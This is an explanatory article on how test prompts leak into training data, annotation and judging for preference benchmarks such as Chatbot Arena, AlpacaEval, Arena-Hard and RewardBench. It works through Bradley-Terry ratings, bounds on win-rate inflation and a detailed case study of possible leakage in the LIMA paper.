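# Leakage of test prompts into training and annotation, and its effect on preference benchmarks

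## How preference benchmarks work and what counts as a leak

A preference benchmark scores a language model by how often people, or another model, prefer its answers to a rival's. Many other benchmarks, such as multiple-choice tests, have an answer key that a program can grade against. A request such as "help me word a complaint to my landlord" has no key because it has many acceptable answers, some plainly better than others. The person or model judging therefore reads two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers use preference scores to check whether a new version has improved, and buyers consult public rankings built on them.

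A benchmark compares models on a set of test prompts. If those prompts were in a model's training data, or if the people who wrote or labelled that data had seen them, the model may win because it was prepared for those prompts. Its score is then a weaker guide to how it will handle other prompts.

### One comparison

The best-known preference benchmark is Chatbot Arena, a free public website, now called Arena, that began collecting votes in April 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes how a single comparison, or "battle", works. A visitor enters a prompt of their own choice, and two anonymous models answer side by side. The visitor can continue the conversation if still undecided, then votes for one model, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. To keep the models anonymous, the operators use a keyword search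 to discard conversations that name a model or a company. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) puts the later total above three million.

A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins, and it depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a model wins 55 comparisons out of 100, loses 25 and ties 20. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of 65%. Dropping the ties gives 55 out of 80, or about 69%. Either rule is acceptable, but two published win rates can be compared only if both were calculated with the same rule.

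Arena voters can answer "both are bad" instead of picking a winner. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. So voters became harder to please while their choice between two answers held steady, which is a good reason to score models by comparison. But if a benchmark counted "both are bad" as half a win for each model, the rise in those votes would pull win rates towards 50% over time, even with no leak and no change in any model.

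### From votes to ratings

A raw win rate depends on the opposition. Winning 60% against weak models is easier than winning 60% against strong ones, and on a site with dozens of models many pairs meet rarely. Arena therefore converts its votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 whose original purpose, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), was close to ranking sports teams. Each language model is a player with one number for its strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, then

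P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning a comparison. The probability depends only on the difference between their strengths, so the analyst can set one model's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it.

In an example with three models, A beats B in 75 of 100 votes, B beats C in 60 of 100, and A and C have not been compared. The odds of A beating B are 3 to 1, so A's strength is ln 3, or about 1.10, above B's. The odds of B beating C are 1.5 to 1, so B's strength is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, above C's. If C's strength is set to zero, B's is 0.41 and A's is 1.50, and the formula predicts that A would beat C about 82% of the time. If A and C are then compared and A wins only 70 of 100 votes, no three strengths reproduce all the results. The fitting procedure instead finds the strengths that make the full set of recorded votes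 most probable.

Arena first published Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Chiang and colleagues explain that it switched to Bradley-Terry coefficients because they are better suited to statistical estimation. The two systems are closely related, and A's lead over B would be about 190 points on the usual Elo scale. Arena still rates models by Bradley-Terry, with an added correction for the style of the answers, and LMArena has publicly released the code as *Arena-Rank*.

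The fit counts a win on a leaked prompt like any other win. Because it estimates all the models' strengths jointly, undeserved wins for A over B also lower B relative to models that B has beaten fairly.

### Three kinds of preference benchmark

Collecting human votes on fresh prompts, as Arena does, is slow and expensive, and a developer cannot wait for thousands of votes after every training run. A cheaper kind of benchmark keeps the pairwise comparison but fixes the prompts in advance and uses a judge model, a language model that picks between answers in place of a human rater.

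AlpacaEval, the simplest example, has 805 fixed instructions chosen to resemble what people typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early chatbot. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the model under test and a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer every instruction. A judge built on GPT-4 Turbo then gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, expressed as a percentage. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three instructions would give a win rate of 60%. The baseline scores 50% against itself by construction.

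Someone who knows what a benchmark's judge prefers can change a model's score substantially without any leaked prompts. When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise, its win rate against its own ordinary answers fell to 22.9%. When they asked for as much detail as possible, it rose to 64.3%. They then used a regression to estimate what the judge would have chosen had both answers been equally long, and the range narrowed to between 41.9% and 51.6%.

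Arena-Hard-Auto, usually shortened to Arena-Hard, takes its fixed prompts from real Arena traffic. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 prompts, removed duplicates, sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics and had GPT-4 Turbo grade each prompt on qualities such as specificity and complexity. They then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500. A judge model compares each answer with a baseline model's answer on a five-point scale, twice, with the order swapped to cancel any bias toward the answer shown first. A Bradley-Terry model then converts these comparisons into scores. Evaluating a model cost about $20, and the resulting ranking agreed closely with Arena's own. However, Arena-Hard is a static benchmark, and Li and colleagues name leakage as a basic weakness of such benchmarks.

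The last kind of benchmark tests reward models, which developers train on preference labels to score answers and then use to train chatbots. Reward models usually rely on the Bradley-Terry formula too, with two answers to one prompt in place of two players. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardBench, where each item contains a prompt, a "chosen" answer and a "rejected" one. The reward model scores the two answers separately, and the item counts as correct if the chosen answer scores higher. Guessing yields 50%. Nobody votes during the test, because the preferences were settled when the benchmark was built.

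RewardBench took many of its prompts from existing tests, including AlpacaEval. Researchers like to show that reward models with high benchmark scores produce good chatbots. If the benchmarks for reward models and chatbots share prompts, exposure to those prompts could raise both scores and inflate the correlation between them. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) set out to fix this problem. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased human queries, which Malik and colleagues checked for overlap with twenty widely used evaluations. Most items ask for the best of four answers, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. Models scored about 20 points lower on average than on the original, but this drop doesn't measure leakage, because the harder format and questions would lower scores even if the prompts were no cleaner. Both versions are still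 used, now also to test judge models, as in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026).

### Where a test prompt can arrive too early

Several people and models handle prompts before anyone publishes a score. A training author writes prompts or example answers used as training data. An annotator labels data by writing answers or choosing between them. A human rater or a judge model chooses between answers in the final evaluation. One person or model can hold more than one of these roles.

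| Point in the process | Who or what handles the prompt | How the test can get in early |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting web text for the first stage of training | A crawler | The text includes a published test set, or pages that quote it |
| Writing training examples | Training author | The author has read the test prompts, or wrote some of them |
| Labelling preferences | Annotator | The pool of prompts for labelling overlaps with the test, or the annotator will later serve as a rater |
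| Generating or grading training data by machine | A teacher model or a reward model | That model has trained on test prompts, or will later act as the judge |
| Comparing unfinished versions | Developer | The developer runs the test, sees the results and adjusts the training |
| Final evaluation | Rater or judge model | The prompts are on time here, but the rater or judge may already have shaped the training data |

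Every Arena-Hard prompt was once a live message on Chatbot Arena, so at least one model had answered it, and somebody may have stored it, before it became a test prompt. Prompts taken from real traffic make a benchmark more realistic, but they aren't guaranteed to be new.

### A definition of leakage

The concept of leakage is older than language models. *Leakage in data mining* (2012) defines it as the introduction of information about the target "that should not be legitimately available to mine from". In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) traced leakage through 329 affected papers in 17 scientific fields. They argue that what counts as legitimate depends on the problem and takes knowledge of the subject to judge. One of their examples is a model that predicted high blood pressure from data that included whether the patient took drugs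 for it. For a new patient, that information would be missing or would reveal the diagnosis, even though nothing was wrong with the column in itself. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) applies the same standard to AI agents, and counts as leakage any information that would be unavailable "when solving a genuinely new task".

In preference benchmarks, leakage is information about the test that reaches training or labelling and would not be available in the use the score should predict. It can happen without bad intent or copied text. Applying this definition requires specifying what the score should predict, and many arguments about leakage are disagreements over that specification.

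Item leakage, the plainest form, occurs when particular test prompts or answers get into the training data, word for word or in paraphrase. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (Ravaut, Ding and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes leaks of the input alone from leaks of the input with its label. RewardBench stores labels, so a whole item can leak, including the verdict. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have no stored verdicts on models that don't exist yet, so usually only the prompt leaks. A prompt alone is less useful than an answer key, but a developer can still have a strong model write an excellent answer to it and train on the result.

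Tuning to the test distribution means training on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, without the test prompts themselves. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes "benchleaking", where test examples are in the training data, from "benchmaxxing", which is targeted optimisation without them. *Beyond Rubrics* openly does a little benchmaxxing, as many studies do. It uses 500 of the 1,763 RewardBench 2 cases to improve the judge's instructions and tests on the remaining 1,263. The test cases stay unseen, so no item leaks, but the score only measures how well the method works on RewardBench-like material after practice on similar material.

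Leakage can also happen through people. Someone who writes training data may remember the test prompts, or an annotator whose choices trained the model may later be one of the benchmark's raters. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a similar case in which a medical study put tissue samples from the same patients into both the training set and the test set, although its claim concerned new patients. They count this kind of dependence as leakage unless the claim is about data with the same dependence. The same reasoning applies to annotators. If a model learns the preferences of forty annotators and is then rated by those same forty, the ratings show that it can please them but leave open whether it would please other people.

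Finally, the judge may be related to the source of the training data. If the model that wrote the training answers, or a sibling of it, later picks the winners, the tested model has in effect been trained on the judge's preferences. Researchers call the resulting favouritism preference leakage. It can happen even when no test prompt enters the training data, because the training answers already contain information about how the judge will mark.

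### Two neighbours that are not leakage

Publishing only the best of many submissions also inflates scores, but by a different mechanism than a leak. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the site's policy as of April 2026, lets providers test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and receive the results privately, each after at least 1,000 votes. If a provider tests ten variants that each have a true win rate of 50%, and each receives 1,000 decisive votes, the measured win rates will have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of the ten will be about 52.4% on average, so a provider who releases that variant and quotes its score will typically overstate its win rate by more than two points. New votes would reveal this error, and Arena marks such a score as preliminary until enough votes have come in after the release. Rerunning the test would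 not reveal a leak, because a model that has trained on the test prompts would get the same inflated score again.

What counts as a leak becomes less clear when providers use private test results to guide further training. Picking the best of ten finished models adds no test information to any model's training, but using the scores or the conversations behind them to decide how to train an eleventh does. Arena shares conversation data from these tests with the providers.

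Raters guessing which model they are reading is a separate problem from leakage. A rater who recognises a company's house style may vote for the brand. That information reaches the rater from the model during the test, whereas leakage carries information from the test into training beforehand. Better anonymity stops the guessing but doesn't prevent leakage.

### Three hard cases

A training author could read all 805 AlpacaEval instructions and then write a thousand examples without copying any of them. A search for matching text would find nothing. By the definition, this is still leakage, through a person, if the reading influenced what the author chose to write about, because nobody who writes for future users gets to read those users' requests first. Knowing what people ask is part of the author's job, but the author could learn it from other material. The useful check is what the author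 would have known without seeing the test. This is hard to establish, since even the author may be unable to say how much the reading mattered. LIMA (2023) discloses contact between the groups writing training and test prompts, so the same uncertainty applies to it.

A developer may train on last month's user prompts and then be scored by votes on this month's. *Assembling Insights* does not count learning from a sequence of earlier tasks as a leak in itself, provided the order of events is respected, since practitioners learn that way too. If the score is meant to predict how well the model will serve the same site's users next month, last month's prompts are fair material. If readers take the score as a guide to how the model will serve people who never visit the site, training on those prompts is at least tuning to the test distribution, and it shades into item leakage where users paste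 in the same prompts month after month. Arena-Hard is a fixed set of old Arena prompts, so training on traffic from the right month could include the test itself. Unequal access to the data also raises a question of fairness, which is a large part of the dispute over Chatbot Arena, but a developer can have an unfair advantage of this kind without any leakage, or the reverse.

The third case is a prompt so common that training data will inevitably contain it, such as a request for a short poem about autumn. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024), a study of leakage in machine learning generally, accepts duplicates across training and test data when future data will contain the same duplicates. That seems right for a live voting site, because users will ask for the autumn poem again and a model that has seen the request many times will be just as well prepared when they do. In a benchmark that claims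 to test how models cope with unfamiliar tasks, the same prompt is a leak, or more sensibly a badly chosen item. Being common also doesn't excuse a prompt that spread across the web because a famous benchmark contained it.

### Disagreement over the label

Researchers define leakage differently. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) uses "leakage" for any flaw that lets a model use information it should not have, and "contamination" only for benchmark data in training data. Ravaut and colleagues define contamination as leakage of evaluation data into training data, which makes the two terms nearly synonymous. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts more kinds of training data as leakage risks, including a benchmark's own training set and even the fixed template used for its questions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*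 would classify same-distribution data as benchmaxxing. In *BaitBench*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) discuss repeated queries to the same evaluator, shared sources and near-duplicates as three ways for the test signal to reach a model. Their view places the many-submissions problem much closer to contamination than the separation above suggests.

People disagree about what counts as a leak partly because they use the word differently, but also because evaluations have different purposes. Some test whether a model can handle what it has never seen, and any training data that closely resembles a test prompt undermines them. *AI Competitions* takes this view of what it calls novelty-centric evaluation. Other evaluations predict how satisfied a known population of users will be, and for that purpose training on similar requests is ordinary preparation. Preference benchmarks are cited for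 both purposes, often in the same announcement. Two careful auditors could therefore examine a model trained on thousands of AlpacaEval-like instructions, none of them from AlpacaEval, and disagree about whether there was a leak.

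## How much a leaked prompt can move a win rate

Suppose a share c of a benchmark's prompts leaked to one model's developer. The model wins a share w0 of its comparisons on the prompts that stayed private and a share w1 on the prompts that leaked. Its published win rate is the weighted average:

total = (1 − c)·w0 + c·w1

If the model would have won w0 everywhere without the leak, the inflation is

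total − w0 = c·(w1 − w0)

That condition is strong because it requires that the two groups of prompts be equally hard for the model and that the leak not change the answers to the other prompts.

If 90 of a benchmark's 300 prompts leaked, the leaked fraction c is 0.3. A model that wins 45% of comparisons on the clean prompts and 60% on the leaked ones has an overall win rate of 0.7 × 45 + 0.3 × 60 = 49.5%, an inflation of 4.5 percentage points. On an Elo-type scale, where a win rate w corresponds to a lead of 400·log10(w / (1 − w)), the model moves from about 35 points behind its rival to about 3 behind, a gain of roughly 31.

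With 300 prompts, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.9 points, so the 95% range extends almost 6 points either way. An inflation of 4.5 points fits inside that range, but it can raise a developer's win rate from 45%, a loss to the rival, to 49.5%, which the developer can announce as a draw. Using more prompts would reduce the noise but not the inflation if the same share of them had leaked.

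Since w1 can't exceed 100%, the inflation can't exceed c·(1 − w0). Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 battles from May to December 2024, and fewer than 1% of the prompts resembled one in a popular benchmark. A model that started at a 45% win rate and won every battle on those prompts would gain about half a point. Roughly a quarter of each day's prompts resembled a prompt from an earlier day. If a developer had trained on all the earlier prompts and gained 15 points on the repeats, the inflation would be nearly 4 points, or somewhat less after Arena removed duplicate greetings. For a fixed public set such as AlpacaEval, c can be 1, in which case the inflation equals the full gain from the leak and no clean prompts remain to measure it with.

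Inflation in Elo points also depends on the opponent. One percentage point of win rate equals about 7 Elo points when the models are evenly matched and about 19 when one of them wins 90% of the time.

### No answer to memorise

An open-ended prompt has no answer key to memorise, but a developer who has the leaked prompt can still add training material on its topic, teach the model a suitable format and tone, or train it on a polished answer. The developer can also tune the answer's length, as the AlpacaEval experiments showed. These changes make the model more likely to win a comparison, though the rival's answer may still be better.

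Few studies have directly measured how much leaked prompts move win rates on preference benchmarks, although researchers have trained models on Arena data and then scored them on Arena-Hard. The best-controlled experiments on open-ended output use tasks with a reference answer. In *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation*, Kocyigit, Briakou and colleagues (2025) planted translation test items in the training data of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The data for some models contained only the source sentences, for others only the reference translations, and for others the matched pairs. The matched pairs raised scores on BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely the output's wording matches a reference translation, by up to 30 points for the larger model and up to about 9 for the smaller one. Source sentences alone had small and inconsistent effects.

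Leaking a preference prompt is most like leaking the source sentence alone, which suggests a modest effect. If the developer then trains on a strong model's answer to the prompt, the leak is closer to the matched pairs. Even then, the 30 BLEU points don't carry over to win rates, because BLEU directly rewards reproducing the reference, whereas a rater choosing between two chatbot answers has no reference to match them against.

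Memorisation also raises scores less when answers are long. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained small models from scratch on web text mixed with up to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems with worked solutions. Scores barely moved with ten copies or fewer and jumped at around 100. The gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers. They also shrank when solutions were longer or words were sampled more randomly. At a common sampling setting, the score of models that had seen 1,000 copies fell by a factor of 40, to the level of models that had seen none. Chatbot answers are usually long, and many chatbots sample with some randomness, so word-for-word recall should matter less in a preference benchmark than in an exam.

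The largest of these models had only 344 million parameters, though, and a chatbot answer needn't be a verbatim copy to win.

*Gaperon* (2025) deliberately included test items from ordinary benchmarks in the last stage of training an 8-billion-parameter English-French model, and the scores rose less than expected.

### Estimated performance gain

An auditor who knows which prompts leaked can compare the model's score on the full benchmark with its score on the clean subset. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call the difference the estimated performance gain. In the notation above it equals c·(w1 − w0), so the worked example has an estimated gain of 4.5 points. (A harsher correction marks every leaked item wrong, which gives a floor for the score, not an estimate.)

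Singh and colleagues judge whether a gain is more than noise by dividing it by the standard error of the score on the clean subset. With 210 clean prompts, that error is about 3.5 points and the ratio is 1.3, below the usual threshold of about 2. This test is cautious because the clean prompts also count towards the full score, so the two scores rise and fall together. Comparing the 90 leaked prompts directly with the 210 clean ones gives a gap of 15 points with a standard error of 6.2, for a ratio of 2.4. Even this comparison would miss a gap of that size about one time in three.

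Singh and colleagues applied the method to 13 benchmarks and seven older models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. For the largest Llama model, they estimated that leakage added 18 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. On COPA and SIQA, two tests of everyday reasoning, up to about half the items overlapped with the training text, but they found no meaningful gain for any model. *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023) had found a similar spread, with accuracy up to 14 points higher on the leaked part of the Chinese exam set C-Eval and hardly any difference on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

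These results show that overlap doesn't always inflate a score, but they don't show that leaks on COPA or SIQA were harmless. The overlap may have been too slight to help, or the models too weak to use it. Singh and colleagues also chose the cut-off for counting an item as leaked that gave the strongest effect, which tends to push the estimates up.

A more basic problem is that leaked prompts may differ from clean ones in difficulty or kind. Li, Guerin and Lin separated questions found online with their answers from questions found alone. Llama-2 70B scored 69% on clean MMLU questions, 72% on those found with answers and 57% on those found without. Seeing a question in advance is unlikely to lower a model's score by 12 points, so the questions that circulate without answers are probably harder. Singh and colleagues acknowledge the opposite risk, that a search for overlap may pick out easy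 items. They also acknowledge that their method finds only correlations.

The same thing can happen with preferences. If the 90 leaked prompts in the worked example were mostly requests for short poems, and the model had always been good at poems, it could win 60% of them and 45% of the rest even if the leak had no effect. One check is to score another model that never had access to the prompts. Suppose it wins 40% on the clean prompts and 50% on the leaked ones against the same rival. Ten points of the first model's 15-point gap then probably reflect the prompts themselves, and the estimated inflation falls from 4.5 points to 1.5. This check works only if the two models have similar strengths and weaknesses.

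The clean subset can also mislead in the other direction, because training on leaked prompts may improve answers to the clean ones. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, split a set of 500 mathematics problems into random halves. They showed each model one solved problem, then trained it on one half without the answers, rewarding the answer that most of its attempts agreed on. Accuracy on the untouched half was almost as high as on the half used for training. An auditor comparing the halves would have estimated a gain close to zero, although the training had raised many models' scores considerably. In the worked example, if the model would have won only 43% without any exposure, the leak added 6.5 points to its total, but the estimated gain would still be 4.5.

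### When both models had the leak

A win rate compares two models, so if a leak helps both, its effects partly cancel. In the Bradley-Terry model, suppose the leak adds g to the tested model's strength on leaked prompts and h to its rival's. Only the difference g − h affects the result. If the rival gains nothing, a rise from 45% to 60% on those prompts corresponds to a g of about 0.61. If the rival gained the same amount, the inflation would vanish, and if it gained half as much, the inflation would drop from 4.5 points to about 2.3. If only the rival gained that amount, the tested model's overall win rate would fall to about 41%, and the benchmark would understate its strength.

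It is easy to overlook the rival model's exposure to test prompts when that model is a benchmark's fixed baseline. Evaluators who use a closed commercial model as baseline or judge have to send it the test prompts, and *HREF* (2024) lists this as an unsolved source of possible leaks. Outsiders usually don't know whether the company then trains on them.

Experiments that prepare all models equally support the idea of cancellation, though they concern practice on a type of task more than leaked items. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, argue that one model family can look better than another because its developers included more task-relevant data. They propose fine-tuning every model on the same task-relevant data before testing. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended this approach in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes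 Language Model Rankings* and found that benchmarks that had ranked the models of one family very differently came close to full agreement. Wang and Heckel report that specialised versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model led the base model by 27 points on average, but the lead almost disappeared after every model received the same training on the test questions. A version trained on the output of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, still kept an advantage.

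Models exposed to the same leaked prompts may not benefit equally. In the translation experiment, matched pairs inflated the larger model's scores 2.5 times as much as the smaller one's. Singh and colleagues found that larger models gained more on about half of their model-benchmark pairs. On some easier tests, larger Llama models gained less, perhaps because they had little room left to improve. Even when two models' gains cancel in a comparison between them, a third model that never saw the prompts will look worse than it is against both.

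### From "the prompts leaked" to "the gain is not real"

A leak of test prompts supports the conclusion that a benchmark has not shown a gain to be real, but the model may still have improved. Critics often go further and argue that the gain is not real, which requires several additional premises.

1. Test prompts, and not just similar requests, reached the training data or the people who produced it. A text match can establish this for particular items if the data is open to inspection. Resemblance alone supports a charge of tuning to the test distribution.

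2. The exposure still affected the model when it took the test. Effects can fade. Kocyigit and colleagues saw a jump of about 70 BLEU points shrink to about 40 over some 100,000 further training steps, and that was after 100 copies of each matched pair. One early sighting of a prompt without an answer may leave no trace in a preference score.

3. The affected answers won comparisons that the model would otherwise have lost. This calls for the same model without the leak, or a good substitute. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, make the point about tests with fixed answers: a lower score on a rewritten test means little unless one knows the score before the leak. They obtained both by taking ten models that had passed three leak checks and deliberately training them on the test. A lower win rate on fresh prompts has the same ambiguity, since the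 fresh prompts may simply suit the model less.

4. The rival did not benefit equally. For a comparison between two closed models, this means knowing something about the training of both.

5. The leak was big enough to account for the gain. If a model rose from 45% to 55% and a tenth of the prompts leaked, the ceiling is 0.1 × 55, or 5.5 points, even if it won every leaked comparison. The other 4.5 points need another explanation, which could be chance, spillover to the clean prompts or a better model.

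6. The improvement does not extend to the use the score should predict. Kocyigit and colleagues tested this with the following year's translation set, which they had kept out of training. With matched pairs, the improvement on the leaked set was up to 26 BLEU points larger than on the new one, so most of it was specific to the leaked items. With source sentences alone, the difference was negligible. For a chatbot, the equivalent is a new set of prompts from the users the score is about, judged by people who had no part in the training.

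## Authors who know the test prompts when they write training examples

The best-documented case of possible leakage through the people who write training examples is LIMA, a chatbot that Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) made by training Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 prompts with carefully chosen answers. They did not use reinforcement learning from human feedback, the further training on people's preferences that rivals such as GPT-4 had received. *LIMA* proposes the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost everything it knows from raw text in the first stage of training, and that later training mainly teaches it a style of answering. The main evidence for the hypothesis was a preference test on 300 prompts, most of which the researchers had written themselves.

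### Two groups of authors

The authors split into Group A and Group B, and each group wrote 250 prompts based on its members' interests and those of their friends. Group A's prompts went into training and into a development set, which the team used to compare versions of the model before the final test. Group B's prompts went into the test.

| Source of prompts | Training | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
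| Group A | 200 | 50 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 230 |
| Reddit's AskReddit forum | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Other websites and an existing task collection | 800 | 0 | 0 |

The team dropped 20 of Group B's prompts as "problematic" without explaining what was wrong with them or who decided.

The split should have kept the test apart from the training data, but Zhou and colleagues report in a footnote that "significant contact between the groups before the annotation process" led to "certain shared priors that can be observed in the data". Shared priors are ideas the groups had in common about what people ask an assistant, or about what a good answer looks like.

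How serious this is depends on what "annotation" means. If it means writing the prompts, the contact came before any test prompt existed, and Group A could have picked up only Group B's general ideas. If it means writing the training answers, Group A may have known actual test prompts by then. In much of the paper the word refers to raters choosing between answers, in which case the contact could have lasted through the writing of both prompts and answers. The footnote is attached to the sentence about creating prompts, which favours the first and least serious reading. But it doesn't give the group sizes, describe what the groups discussed or what precautions they took, or report how similar the two sets of prompts turned out to be. It is also unclear whether Group A alone wrote the training answers, because the paper's table of sources credits Group A while the text uses only "we".

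Keeping the groups apart would not have removed all the similarity between their prompts, because most of the authors were language-model researchers writing about what interested them and their friends. One published training prompt asks for advice on going to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, for the first time. A colleague in Group B could have had the same idea independently.

Nobody has shown that a Group B prompt entered LIMA's training set, so the footnote is not evidence of item leakage. On the mildest reading, it describes people doing something close to tuning to the test distribution, perhaps by accident.

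### From contact to a vote

If the two groups talk about what people want from an assistant and personal advice comes up, Group A might then write advice prompts for training and Group B might write them for the test. The published examples include an advice prompt from the nervous conference-goer in the training set and one in the test set from a parent whose bright six-year-old finds other children boring.

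The authors wrote their training answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it, because early experiments had shown that this consistency helped. Their answer to the conference-goer acknowledges that a first conference can be bewildering, then lists tips. LIMA's answer to the parent acknowledges that it can be tough when a child is ahead of her peers, then lists ideas. The model had been trained on that pattern many times, since the authors chose a version that had gone through the training data between five and ten times. People often ask for advice, so this doesn't prove that the authors' contact with the test prompts caused the resemblance, but it shows how training can prepare a model for a prompt it has never seen.

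The development set was another possible route for leakage. Zhou and colleagues picked the final version of the model by hand, using its answers to Group A's 50 development prompts. An early version had also struggled with development prompts that specified a structure, such as a summary in bullet points, so they added six training examples with format constraints, and the model's answers to such prompts improved greatly. This is a normal use of a development set, but if Group A's prompts resembled Group B's, fixing failures on the first set would also have fixed failures on the second. The large effect of six examples also suggests that Group A's 200 examples, about a tenth of the training text, were enough to make a difference.

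Crowd workers, not the authors, made the main comparisons. They read a prompt and two answers, imagined that they had asked the question, and chose the better answer or neither. Shared priors could therefore affect the score only through what LIMA had learned to write.

The team also measured agreement between raters on 50 comparisons. A pair of raters scored one point for the same verdict and half a point if only one of them chose "neither". Crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time and with the authors 81%, while authors agreed with each other 78%. GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time and with authors 79%. Random choices among the three options would score about 56%. The authors evidently judged answers much as the other raters did. These figures can't reveal shared priors in the prompts, because such priors would leave them unchanged.

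### Training dialogues written after the test

A smaller experiment in the same paper probably involved closer knowledge of the test than anything described in the footnote. Zhou and colleagues held ten live conversations with LIMA, whose training data contained only single questions and answers. In six of them, it failed to follow the prompt within three exchanges. They then gathered 30 training dialogues, ten of which they wrote themselves, retrained the model, and tested it with conversations based on the same ten prompts. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46.

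If the work happened in the order given in the paper, the people who wrote and edited the training dialogues already knew the test prompts and had seen the model fail on them. They also reported grading the replies themselves. Much of the improvement may be real, since any dialogue training should help a model that has had none. They could easily have checked how much of it carried over by testing the model on ten new opening prompts.

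### What a leak would change in the main result

The paper's best-known figure is that LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. That figure counts every tie in LIMA's favour. A forum post, *MetaAI*, objects to this and lists the shares of wins and losses separately. The last column below counts a tie as half a win.

| LIMA against | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | Win rate |
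|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 63.5% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54.5% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45.5% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 30.5% |

Group B wrote 77% of the test prompts, so the share of prompts that a leak could have affected is too large to put a useful limit on the inflation. It is more informative to calculate how large the effect would have to be to overturn a result. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model, would disappear if shared priors had added 6 points to LIMA's win rate on Group B's prompts. That lead is also less than two standard errors, so it is uncertain even without a leak. The effect would have to be almost 18 points to erase LIMA's lead over Alpaca 65B, which had the same base model but was trained on 52,000 machine-written examples. LIMA lost to GPT-4, and a leak would mean that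 the true gap was larger than the measured one.

The rivals had no access to Group A's examples, so the full effect would remain in the comparison. But Zhou and colleagues point out that the commercial models may have been trained on millions of real user prompts, a different and probably much larger advantage.

Some of the paper's other findings are safer. To study the diversity, quality and quantity of training data, the authors trained 7-billion-parameter models only on material from Stack Exchange and wikiHow. These models used no training data from Group A, so shared priors can't explain why filtering out poor answers helped, or why increasing the data up to 16-fold didn't.

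### The check on unfamiliar prompts

The LIMA paper tested whether the model depended on familiar material. The researchers graded its answers to 50 random test prompts and rated 50% excellent, 38% acceptable and 12% failures. For 43 of the 50, the training set had an example with a somewhat related format, such as a letter or a request for advice. The researchers added 13 more "out-of-distribution" prompts to the seven without a related example. They rated 45% of the answers to these 20 prompts excellent, 35% acceptable and 20% failures.

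If LIMA had done well only because it was trained on similar prompts, it should have done much worse on the unfamiliar formats, and it did not. But 9 excellent answers to 20 unfamiliar prompts are compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 66%. The 50% figure is also a poor comparison because it includes seven of the unfamiliar prompts. Depending on the results for those seven, the excellent rate on the 43 familiar prompts was between 42% and 58%, and the failure rate was at most 14%, compared with 20% on the unfamiliar ones.

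The check also sorted prompts by format, but the concern in the footnote is who wrote them. A prompt for a stand-up routine mocking a Californian power company counts as unfamiliar because no training example was a stand-up routine, yet the topic could reflect interests that the two groups shared. The authors did the grading themselves. They graded only LIMA's responses, so the unfamiliar prompts may have been easier or harder for any model.

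The safety results have a similar weakness. The training set contained 13 prompts with toxic or malevolent content, and the test set had 30 sensitive ones. LIMA answered 80% of those safely, including six of the ten with malicious intent. *MetaAI* objects that LIMA's authors had written most of the test themselves, and that people are bad at finding flaws in their own designs. It adds that they didn't give the rival models the same safety test. Still, failing four of the ten malicious prompts hardly suggests that LIMA was trained specifically for this test.

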